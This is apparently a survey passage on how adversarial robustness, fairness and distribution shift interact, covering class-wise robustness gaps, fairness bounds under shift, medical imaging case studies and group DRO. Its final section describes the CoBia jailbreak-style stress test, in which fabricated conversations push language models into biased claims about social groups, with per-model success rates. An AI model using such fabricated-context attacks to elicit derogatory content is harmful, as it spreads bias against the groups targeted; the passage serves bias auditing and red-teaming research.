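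The same classes do badly under many training methods. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a robustness score for each class in 17 published CIFAR-10 models. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four, probably because the two look alike. Duddu and colleagues report from earlier studies that the gap between classes grows with the size of the attacks used in training, but does not depend on the amount of training data or network size. Cresswell lists skewed features inherited from pretraining (earlier training on another dataset) as another possible cause.

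### From classes to groups of people

A gap in a classifier's performance between cats and cars is not unfair to anyone. Xu and colleagues warn that a robustly trained face identification system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others, but their experiments don't include images of people.

A gap in accuracy between classes can become a gap between groups if the groups contain the classes in different proportions. Suppose an adversarially trained lending model is right about 90% of repayers and 70% of defaulters in every group. If half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay, the model is right about 80% of group A and 74% of group B. It satisfies equalized odds but misses accuracy parity by six points. That six-point gap is the 20-point gap between classes multiplied by the 30-point difference in the groups' repayment rates (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06).

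Groups can also differ in how close their members are to the decision boundary. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias and measure it, for a group P and a distance τ, as

| Pr(d(x) > τ, for x in P) − Pr(d(x) > τ, for x not in P) |

Here d(x) is the distance from x to the boundary, and both probabilities cover only people the model classifies correctly. If 30% of one group and 70% of another are more than τ from the boundary, the robustness bias is 0.4, even if the model classifies everyone correctly and would pass an ordinary fairness test.

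Nanda and colleagues trained several networks to predict people's age group from the UTKFace photographs. In every network, photographs of people labelled Black were closer to the boundary than the rest, and photographs of people labelled Asian were farther from it. They estimated these distances from the size of successful attacks, and checked the estimates on a simpler model where they could calculate the distance exactly. The estimates were correct about whether a class or group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases.

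This is good evidence that some groups are easier to attack than others, but the measure doesn't adjust for age. In every network, photographs of children under 15 were more robust and those of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust, so a group with many children in the dataset would look robust for that reason alone. The networks also had ordinary training, so the result describes a gap that exists before anyone adds a defence.

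Rivas and Frank compared the effects of ordinary and adversarial training on groups of people in the Adult census data. Adversarial training left the demographic parity gap on unaltered data almost unchanged, but the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points for logistic regression and from 8.0 to 8.7 for a small neural network. These gaps varied by four to five points across three runs, so the increases might be noise. Rivas and Frank also cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds. Together the two studies suggest some harm to women, but both use only the Adult data.

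### Reweighting and larger training attacks

Most remedies were designed for gaps between classes. Xu and colleagues proposed one that works like this:

1. Start from a network that has already had adversarial training, and set aside 300 training images from each class.
2. On those images, measure each class's natural error and its boundary error, which counts correct answers that an attack can flip.
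3. If either error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as five points, give that error more weight in the loss for that class.
4. Train the network further with the new weights, and repeat from the second step until every class is within the tolerance.

When Xu and colleagues put extra weight on boundary error only for pictures of deer, the boundary error for deer fell but the natural error rose. They therefore tried a second method, which trains with larger attacks, up to twice the usual size, for any class with a high boundary error. This lowered the boundary error for deer without raising the natural error.

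The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of five points. TRADES is a version of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness. (The paper's figures for standard adversarial training differ by about a point between this comparison and the one by class.)

| Method | Average, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
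| Standard adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, low robustness weight | 85.4% | 68.8% | 42.3% | 15.3% |
| TRADES, high robustness weight | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| An older reweighting method | 80.8% | 71.7% | 41.8% | 19.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, larger attacks | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
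| Xu and colleagues, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Combining the two methods raised the worst class's accuracy under attack by 13 points and lowered average accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 points. Average accuracy under attack also rose, perhaps because the model trained on larger attacks for some classes. On a larger network, the combination raised the worst class's accuracy under attack from 21% to 33% and lowered each average by about a point. On the house numbers, all four figures improved.

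Fairness between classes therefore requires a fairly small trade-off here, but even with the best method, the network misclassifies about 70% of examples in the worst class under PGD, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

### Distance, targets and margins

Nanda and colleagues tried a remedy that acts directly on distance from the boundary and applies to groups of people as well as classes. They added a penalty to the loss for the difference between the share of a group that is farther than τ from the boundary and the corresponding share of everyone else. The penalty reduced robustness bias in their tests. However, training could also reduce the difference by moving the boundary closer to the better-protected group, which would lower that group's protection, just as a parity constraint can lower the approval rate of the group approved more often. A developer who uses the penalty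 should check each group's distances as well as the difference between them.

Other methods account for which wrong answer an attack produces. An attack moves an image from a source class, such as cat, to a target class, such as dog. Classes can differ in how easily attacks move images out of them and in how often attacks move images into them. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) tries to balance both. According to *FERD* (2025), it adjusts the strength of the training attacks for each class and adds a constraint that favours a uniform distribution. *FERD* also describes two methods for training a small network to imitate a larger robust one. One gives difficult classes more weight, and the other varies how much the training labels for each class are softened by spreading some probability over the wrong answers. Shah and colleagues list several more recent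 methods, including one that optimizes the worst class directly.

Training can narrow the accuracy gap between classes without hurting the classes that already had high accuracy. The margin regularization in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity* raised accuracy in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, by 9.1 points for cats and 0.7 for cars, and raised the average from 78% to 82%. This shows that some of the missing accuracy on hard classes can be recovered, but the network was not trained adversarially, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy on attacked images.

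### Do certified defences share the problem?

A robustness certificate covers one input at a time, so it can be strong for one image and weak for another. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, shows how this happens. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a share p of the copies get the winning answer, a standard certificate covers every change smaller than

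σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5. A car recognized in 99% of its noisy copies gets a certified distance of 1.16, while a cat recognized in 70% gets only 0.26. An image that is easily confused with another class gets a less decisive vote and so a weaker guarantee.

Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs again had high error rates, with and without an attack, and cars and ships had low ones. Nanda and colleagues used smoothing certificates as a second measure of distance on UTKFace. People labelled Black were again less protected than others, and people labelled Asian were more protected. This measure is less reliable than the attacks, because it matched the direction of the exact calculation in only 101 of 151 cases. Still, the evidence suggests that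 certified defences have the same problem as adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues use a certified score to audit models after training. For each image, they subtract the highest probability the model gives any wrong class from the probability it gives the right one, then multiply the difference by √(π/2), or about 1.25. The score is zero if the model is wrong. They treat this score as a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the image to fool the model, and average it within each class. They found that models with higher average scores also had wider gaps between their best and worst classes, and concluded that improving robustness with current methods may make fairness worse.

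Their figures also support a more favourable conclusion. One model's score averaged 0.11, ranging from 0.05 for its worst class to 0.17 for its best. Another's averaged 0.53, ranging from 0.34 to 0.65. The second model has the wider gap, but its worst class scores twice as high as the first model's best. Relative inequality, which Shah and colleagues measure with the Gini coefficient used for incomes, tends to be lower in the high-scoring models. The score also partly reflects how confident a model is. In a standard test with strong attacks, the two models' accuracies were 74.5% and 78.8%, much closer together than their scores.

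### Can overfitting and memorization predict side effects?

To explain side effects like these, Duddu and colleagues conjecture that a defence against one risk affects other risks by changing how much the model overfits or memorizes. Overfitting is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorization is measured for a single record, as the probability that the model gets the record right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets it right after training without it. If these probabilities are 95% and 40%, the memorization score is 0.55.

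Several factors influence overfitting and memorization, including the size of the training set, the number of rare classes, and the distance between the training records and the decision boundary. Duddu and colleagues use published studies to note whether each defence and each risk tends to rise or fall with each factor. They then look for a factor that a defence and a risk share to predict a side effect. If both rise or both fall with that factor, the defence should increase the risk, and if they move in opposite directions, the defence should reduce it.

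The factor shared by fairness and evasion is the distance from inputs to the decision boundary. Fairness constraints are associated with shorter distances, which make a model easier to fool, so the framework predicts that fairness makes evasion easier. This prediction does not independently support the same claim by Tran and colleagues, because the framework's evidence about distance comes from their work.

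The framework is worse at predicting how adversarial training affects fairness. The shared factor is the number of rare classes. Having more of them makes adversarial training less effective and discrimination worse. Because these effects go in opposite directions, the rule predicts that adversarial training reduces discrimination, but the studies in the survey found that it widened gaps. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't cover this case, because members of a rare class need not belong to a minority group. The studies they cite for the wider gaps also compare classes, so the survey cannot settle how adversarial training affects groups of people.

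The framework has had some success elsewhere. It predicted that a group fairness constraint would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from a model's outputs. In a test on census data with ten attributes per person, the constraint raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. The constraint made almost no difference with 20 or 30 attributes, when reconstruction was already difficult. Duddu and colleagues say the framework identifies correlations, not causes. It is most useful as a list of possible side effects for a developer to test.

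### Comparing models on several measures

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues warn that a system optimized for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They say that optimizing for accuracy alone also tends to harm robustness and fairness, and that it may be impossible to maximize all three at once. They advise developers to measure these properties together and to compare methods on a Pareto plot, which has one axis for each property. A method is Pareto inefficient if some other method is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. The remaining methods form the Pareto front.

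For CIFAR-10, for example, Xu and colleagues report average accuracy on unaltered images and the worst class's accuracy under attack. The older reweighting method scores 80.8% and 19.9%. Their own reweighting method is better on both measures, at 84.0% and 26.7%. Their combined method scores 83.0% and 30.5%, so a developer choosing between their two methods has to decide whether gaining nearly four points for the worst class is worth losing one point of average accuracy.

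Which methods are on the front depends on the choice of axes. TRADES with a high robustness weight looks inefficient on these two measures, at 80.4% and 22.4%. Adding average accuracy under attack as a third axis puts it on the front, because its 50.7% is the highest in the table. The illustration by Vassilev and colleagues plots only accuracy against robustness, so it could not show that a model is robust on average but weak for one group.

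Rivas and Frank's results allow a similar comparison for groups of people. These are their averages for logistic regression under attack, with and without the demographic parity budget.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.0 points, favouring men |
| Adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 16.1 points, favouring men |
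| Adversarial, loosest parity budget | 70.7% | 15.4 points | 9.8 points, favouring men |
| Adversarial, tightest parity budget | 59.0% | 0.3 points | 19.9 points, favouring women |

With the loosest budget, the adversarially trained model beat the ordinary one on all three measures. A model can therefore be harder to fool and fairer than an ordinary one, at least on this dataset and against this attack. It may still be less accurate on unaltered data, where balanced accuracy with a medium budget was 69.1%, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary model.

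The model trained with the tightest budget has the smallest gap in favourable predictions, so it is on the Pareto front if fairness means demographic parity. It is not on the front if fairness means equal true positive rates, because adversarial training with no budget gives higher accuracy and a smaller gap in those rates. A developer who plots only the fairness measure used in training would not notice this.

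## Does fairness survive when the data change?

A lender that has chosen a model from a Pareto plot knows how the model treats applicants like those in its test data. Next year's applicants may differ, even if nobody attacks the lender. Whether the model stays fair depends on what has changed and on which measure of fairness the lender uses. Some changes break demographic parity without affecting equalized odds, while others do the reverse.

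### Four kinds of change

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines two standard kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but people with the same inputs are as likely to repay as before. This could happen if the lender opened branches in a poorer city. In a label shift, the groups' repayment rates change, but the repayers in each group still look like earlier repayers and the defaulters like earlier defaulters. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) also describes demographic shift, in which the sizes of the groups change. The link between input and outcome can also change, so that an income that used to be enough to repay a loan no longer is.

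The table shows what each kind of shift can do to a model that satisfied all three fairness measures and has not been retrained.

| What changes | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Accuracy parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chance of repaying, given the inputs | Can break | Can break | Can break |
| Base rates | Inputs of repayers and of defaulters | Can break | Holds | Can break |
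| Group sizes | Everything within each group | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Link between input and outcome | Inputs | Holds | Can break | Can break |

The entries follow from what each measure averages over. The model's decisions depend only on its inputs, so a group's approval rate cannot change while the distribution of its inputs stays the same, even if repayments change. Equalized odds is computed separately for repayers and defaulters, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) states both conditions formally. The demographic parity gap stays the same at a new site if the inputs have the same distribution there within each group, and the equalized odds gap does if they have the same distribution within each combination of group and outcome.

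A change in inputs can make a model unfair by all three measures even if its accuracy on each kind of applicant stays the same. Suppose the model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, and a fifth of each group is self-employed. Both groups then have an error rate of 10%. If half of group B's new applicants are self-employed, that group's error rate rises to 17.5%.

A change in group sizes alone doesn't affect accuracy parity if the lender compares the groups' error rates with each other, but it can if the lender compares each group's rate with the overall rate, as in Tran and colleagues' version. The lender in the first example passed that version with a tolerance of two percentage points. If group A, which has a 15% error rate, grows to 90% of applicants, the overall rate rises to 14.7%. The lender then fails because the model is too accurate for group B, whose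 12% error rate is 2.7 points below the overall rate.

### One fall in repayment, two outcomes

Suppose that half of each group would repay, and that the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. It satisfies all three measures. Then a large employer closes, and the share of group B who would repay falls from 50% to 20%. A group's approval rate is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

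Group B's approval rate was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. If the closure is a pure label shift, the rate is now 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. Group A's rate is still 45%, so there is now a demographic parity gap of 21 points, while equalized odds still holds exactly. The lender in the first example failed demographic parity with these same approval rates. A model that was once fair by every measure could have reached them without being changed.

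The closure could also change the link between input and outcome. Suppose it turns 30 of every 50 repayers in group B into defaulters at random, without changing their answers on the form. The base rate again falls from 50% to 20%, but the consequences differ.

| Group B, per 100 applicants | Before | Label shift | Link changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 | 4 |
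| Would default, approved | 5 | 8 | 29 |
| Would default, refused | 45 | 72 | 51 |
| **Approval rate** | 45% | 24% | 45% |
| **True positive rate** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| **Error rate** | 15% | 12% | 33% |

In the last column, demographic parity still holds but equalized odds fails. A lender that knows only that repayment has fallen in group B can't tell which of its fairness measures has failed. It would notice the label shift within weeks because approvals drop, but the change in the last column leaves approvals as they were and becomes visible only when borrowers default.

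### Why equalized odds survives a label shift

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result for base rates that change by different amounts in different groups. Equalized odds always carries over, as long as the inputs of repayers and defaulters within each group stay the same. Demographic parity usually does not. When a group's base rate changes, its approval rate changes by

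(true positive rate − false positive rate) × change in base rate

In the example, this is 0.7 × 30 points, or 21 points. Demographic parity can hold both before and after the shift only if this product is the same for both groups. That happens if the model is useless, which makes both products zero, or if the base rates happen to move by offsetting amounts. The better the model separates repayers from defaulters, the more each point of change in the base rate widens the gap.

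Predictive parity, which requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay in every group, also fails in the example. The share of approved applicants in group B who would repay falls from 89% before the closure to 67% after it.

Asiaee and Aryan also propose a repair that needs no new repayment records. The lender estimates each group's new base rate from the applications alone. In the example, an approval rate of 24% implies a base rate of (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The lender then corrects the model's probabilities for the new base rates and picks a separate threshold for each group so that approval rates match again.

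On synthetic data with swapped base rates, the repair reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0 and lowered accuracy by about two points. Matching the approval rates without correcting the probabilities reduced the gap to 2.3 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing the thresholds. This is expected because a lender can see its own approval rates without knowing who will repay. The repair also raised the equalized odds gap from about 3 points to 15, so a lender that insists on demographic parity after a label shift gives up equalized odds, which had survived the shift.

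The method was similarly effective on the Adult census data. With base rates of 15% in one group and 40% in the other, the gap fell from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. But Asiaee and Aryan created these shifts by resampling, which guarantees that neither high earners' nor low earners' inputs change. The experiments therefore show that the method works when its assumption is true, but not how often it is true. If the link between input and outcome has changed, as in the last column of the table, the estimated base rate will be wrong.

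### Bounds for a limited shift

A lender may not know how its applicants will change but may be willing to assume a limit. Chen and colleagues ask how unfair a fixed model could become if an adversary chose the new data within that limit. Their answer is a worst-case claim about fairness, similar in form to the claims that certificates make about adversarial examples. For a label shift with two groups, they prove that

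new gap ≤ old gap + Σ B_g · |true positive rate of g − false positive rate of g|

The gap is the demographic parity gap, the sum runs over the groups, and B_g is the most that group g's base rate may change. If only group B's base rate can change, by up to 30 points, the bound is 21 points, which exactly matches the example. If both base rates can change that much, the bound is 42 points. The bound doesn't depend on the direction of the changes, so it stays at 42 points even if a recession hits both groups equally and no gap opens.

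For a covariate shift, the corresponding bound is

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √( β_g · (1 − β_g) · Var(ω_g) )

β_g is the group's approval rate, and ω_g is how many times as common each kind of applicant becomes. Suppose the lender approves 45% of group B, and half of the group's applicants are of kinds that become 1.2 times as common while the other half become 0.8 times as common. The variance of ω is 0.04, so the gap can grow by at most 10 points under the bound. The true worst case is 9 points, when every approved applicant is of a kind that becomes more common. The bound is largest for approval rates near 50%.

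Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. They applied models from one state to data from another, and models from 2014 to data from 2018 in the same state. A statistical test suggested that states differed mainly in their inputs, and that the main change over time was in the share of high earners. Over time, the label shift bound was above the measured value, as an upper bound should be, and of the right order of magnitude. Between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some of the thresholds they tried.

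To use either bound, a lender has to know how large the shift can be and be confident that it is of only one kind. Chen and colleagues point out that a lender cannot simply add the two bounds when inputs and base rates both change, and this is a serious restriction in practice.

### A fair model or no model

A different approach builds the guarantee into training. In 2022, Giguere and colleagues introduced Shifty, a family of algorithms for demographic shift. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes how they work. The developer splits the training data in two and trains a fair model on the first part. The algorithm then uses the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on how unfair the model will be in use, given the expected population shares, which the developer supplies exactly or as ranges. If the limit is acceptable, the algorithm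 returns the model. Otherwise, it returns nothing.

Changing the sizes of two groups doesn't alter the gap between them, so the guarantee matters most when the mix of some other characteristic, such as age, changes within the groups. Suppose a lender requires the true positive rates of men and women to be within five points of each other. Its model approves 80% of creditworthy men of any age, 82% of creditworthy women under 40, and 70% of creditworthy women aged 40 or over. If four-fifths of the creditworthy women are under 40, women's true positive rate is 79.6%, and the gap is 0.4 points. If only two-fifths are under 40, the rate is 74.8%, and the gap is 5.2 points. A developer who expects the younger women's share to be anywhere between these values should get no model, even before allowing for sampling error, because the gap could exceed the limit.

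The refusal is a strength because a developer learns before deployment that the guarantee is unavailable. The main weakness is the assumption that only the shares change. If younger women's finances also change, the calculation on the second part of the data no longer describes the people who will apply.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with the original code. They confirmed that Shifty reliably guarantees fairness under demographic shift but could not verify that it does so without losing accuracy. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with a method that adjusts the training data to the expected shift and then trains a new model. The new model was fairer than Shifty's on synthetic data and on COMPAS, with similar or higher accuracy, even though the researchers gave Shifty the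 exact test distribution. They attribute this to Shifty only selecting among models trained on the old data. However, a smaller fairness gap in these tests does not provide the guarantee that Shifty does.

### Medical models at new sites

Schrouff and colleagues studied how moving real medical models to new settings affects their fairness. Their first model identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient records. They trained it ten times on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on test cases from the same sites and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

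To find out why, they compared the two datasets one variable at a time, reweighting the cases so that the causes of each variable matched. The Colombian patients were older. After adjusting for age and sex, three of 27 categories of skin condition still differed in frequency, and the images differed even between patients with the same condition, age and sex. Because the data differed in all three ways, none of the conditions for fairness to carry over was met, and neither of Chen and colleagues' bounds would have applied.

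The second case shows that a fairness intervention can backfire. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care whether they would stay for more than three days. The training data came from 17,641 patients in the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital, and the new data came from 10,442 patients in its two cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the model's outputs to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units.

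| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap, after adjustment | Almost 0 | 0.16 |
| Equalized odds gap, before adjustment | Not near 0 | 0.05 |
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups, before | About 7 points | About 7 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups, after | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The adjustment worked in the general units, where it was made, but tripled the equalized odds gap in the cardiac units. This is probably because the original model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units but better than others in the cardiac units, so a correction that helped this age group in the general units added to its advantage in the cardiac units. Before the adjustment, the accuracy gap was about the same size in both, so a developer who compared only the size of the gap would have had no warning.

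### Thousands of chest X-ray models

Two models are too few to show how common this is. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks differed in the finding they were trained to detect, the patient characteristic used to define groups, the training method and its settings. Yang and colleagues then tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. To measure fairness, they compared groups on the error most likely to harm a patient, which for most findings was a missed disease.

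Ordinary training left large gaps between patient groups in Boston. For example, the networks' miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several fairness interventions closed such gaps there with little loss in overall performance, but the fairer models sometimes did worse on other clinical measures. In particular, the reliability of their predicted probabilities could vary more between groups.

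A model's overall performance in Boston predicted its performance elsewhere well, but its fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's gap across age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for groups defined by sex and race was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of finding and characteristic, the correlation was negative in five, positive but below 0.5 in three, and at least 0.5 in the other eight. Fairness in Boston was therefore often informative, but a hospital could not know in advance whether it would be.

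A fairness gap can open when a model is used in a new place and its errors increase more for one group than another. Yang and colleagues took a model trained in California to recognize X-rays with no disease and tested it in Boston. In California, it wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost equal rates. In Boston, the rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Reducing the California gap further would not have helped, because it was already close to zero.

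They also asked how developers should choose a model for a hospital whose data they have not seen. Across 42 settings, choosing the model whose internal representation of the image contained the least information about the patient's group worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on the developer's own data. The reported p-values for this comparison are extremely small, but they seem to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages, which add no evidence beyond the 42 overlapping settings.

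Later work makes the explanation less certain. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, adapted one large pretrained X-ray network in several ways. Its early layers revealed the least about patients' race, yet models built on them had the largest gaps between groups. This doesn't directly contradict Yang and colleagues' result, because they trained whole networks, while Gupta and colleagues kept theirs fixed and changed what they built on top. Still, a representation that reveals little about race doesn't prove that a model will be fair.

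Testing a model at the new site would show whether it stays fair there, but researchers often skip this step. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound. Only 27 tested a model on data from a centre that had not contributed to training, and accuracy there dropped by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

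### Do fairness interventions help accuracy after a shift?

A fairness intervention can improve accuracy on new data if it stops the model from relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. In the standard Waterbirds test, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. A network can do well in training by detecting water, but it then fails on waterbirds shown on land.

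A network can use a patient's age or sex as a shortcut. If most of the older patients in a training set are ill, for example, it can learn to predict illness from signs of age. Fair representation learning tries to prevent this by training the network so that its internal representation does not reveal the patient's group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) compares this approach with ordinary training on biased image data and finds that the effect on accuracy depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. Where that was easy, fair representation learning made the model more accurate for the disadvantaged group and no less accurate for the others. A network can't use a characteristic as a shortcut unless it can detect it, so the method has little to offer where the images barely reveal the group.

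Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, works on the loss instead. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

minimize over θ: max over g of L(θ; D_g)

For Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the parameters on the weighted loss. Waterbirds on land soon have a large weight, so relying on water in the background to identify waterbirds no longer reduces the weighted loss.

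The formula has the same structure as adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses a mix of groups instead of a change to each input. Suppose a model's losses on two groups are 0.2 and 0.6. Its average loss is 0.24 if the second group makes up a tenth of the population and 0.40 if it makes up half, but no mix can raise the average above 0.6. Minimizing the worst group's loss therefore also minimizes the worst average loss that any demographic shift could cause. As with Shifty, this holds only if the distribution of data within each group stays the same. A large network can memorize a small group's training examples, so developers usually have to combine group DRO with measures against overfitting.

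Raising the worst group's accuracy usually lowers average accuracy somewhat on data like the training data. In Mehta (2025), *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.3% to 73.8% and lowered the average from 97.2% to 93.1%. On the Adult data, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 71.2% to 78.9% and lowered the average from 84.3% to 82.1%.

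Whether that is a good trade depends on the shift. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 97% of the majority and 62% of the minority correctly, while a group DRO model classifies 93% and 74% correctly. The ordinary model is more accurate overall if the minority makes up less than a quarter of the population, and the group DRO model is more accurate if it makes up more. An intervention that lowers accuracy on the test set can therefore raise it in use. The results of Schrouff and colleagues show that this improvement is not guaranteed, because the gap they corrected was not the gap the model had in the cardiac units.

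### Are fairness and shift the same problem?

Since group DRO serves both purposes, one might suspect that unfairness and sensitivity to shift are a single problem. Mehta makes a formal version of this claim. The bias of a model is defined there as

I(Ŷ; A | Y)

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the model's decision Ŷ reveals about an attribute A once we know the true outcome Y. The attribute can be a person's group, a picture's background or the site the data came from. The score is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds for that attribute. Mehta's main theorem is that if a model has similar scores on two problems whose inputs overlap enough, its worst-group accuracy on them will be similar too. A remedy for one problem should then work on the other.

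The definition helps show what the problems have in common, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose a lender's model is right about every applicant, and two groups have identical finances, with half of each repaying. The score is zero. If the link between input and outcome then breaks completely, so that repayment becomes a coin toss, the decisions are no longer related to repayment. They are still unrelated to group, so the score remains zero. The overlap between the two problems is 0.5, well above the 0.2 that Mehta gives as a typical minimum. The theorem allows no difference in worst-group accuracy, but that accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%.

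Mehta also derives a conversion rate between two kinds of problem. If α is the difference between how often the attribute occurs with each outcome, the spurious correlation should do as much harm as an imbalance between groups of

(1 + α) / (1 − α)

to one. When 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds have water behind them, α is 0.8 and the ratio is 9 to 1. But with equal numbers of each bird, 9 to 1 is simply the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds among the pictures with water. The formula describes the same dataset in a second way, and it doesn't show that a different dataset with a 9 to 1 imbalance would do equal harm.

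The experiments do not support the claim either. Mehta reports that predicted and observed differences in worst-group accuracy agreed closely for six pairs of problems. For one pair, the CelebA photographs and a set of online comments, the paper gives the observed difference as 5.1 points, but the accuracies it reports elsewhere differ by 10 to 12 points for every training method.

A narrower equivalence does hold. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider what happens to a model's overall rate of favourable decisions when only the sizes of two groups change. If the model favours 80% of one group and 40% of the other, and a share π of the population belongs to the second group, the overall rate is

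0.8 − 0.4 · π

The rate falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1, and the size of that change is the demographic parity gap. A model therefore satisfies demographic parity if and only if its overall rate does not depend on group sizes. Taturyan and colleagues prove a similar result for equal opportunity, where the overall true positive rate must stay constant.

Demographic parity makes the total number of approvals predictable when the mix of applicants changes, which gives lenders a second reason to want it. It does not protect against other shifts. Before the employer closed, the lender approved 45% of applicants whatever the mix of the two groups, but the fall in group B's base rate still opened a gap of 21 points.

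## How do bias and security interact in language models?

A lending model approves or rejects every applicant, so an auditor can compare its decisions across groups. A language model can also decline to answer. Developers use safety training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, including requests for derogatory claims about groups. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Refusals matter for both fairness and security because they can hide a bias from an auditor and may protect some groups better than others.

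### Biases behind refusals

*CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) tested 11 models with fabricated conversations in which the model appeared to have already made a biased claim about a social group, then checked whether the model rejected a biased follow-up question. The test covered 112 groups and used two conversation formats. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of answers that a judging model classed as biased. Numbers after the model names are parameter counts in billions.

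| Model | Asked directly | First format | Second format | Either format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 19.6% | 77.1% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 35.7% | 57.4% | 72.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 31.4% | 40.8% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (16) | 16.5% | 17.9% | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 2.3% | 16.2% | 18.7% | 27.2% |

An auditor who asked only direct questions would have rated Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini about equally, although Llama 3.3 did much worse under attack. The last column exaggerates the effect because it gives the attack two chances. For DeepSeek-V2, neither format alone did much better than a direct question.

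The percentages also depend on the judge, which was Llama 3.3, one of the models under test. When IBM's Granite Guardian was the judge, Llama 3.3's rate was 48.8% rather than 85.5%, but Granite Guardian's verdicts matched those of human annotators only slightly more often than expected by chance.

A model that goes along with a fabricated conversation may simply be compliant, in which case the result reveals little about its ordinary answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues partly accept this objection, describing their results as signals from a stress test and saying that real users are unlikely to have such conversations. Compliance alone would not explain why the rates were highest for national origin and generally lower for race, religion and sexual orientation, but safety training that covers some categories more thoroughly than others could.

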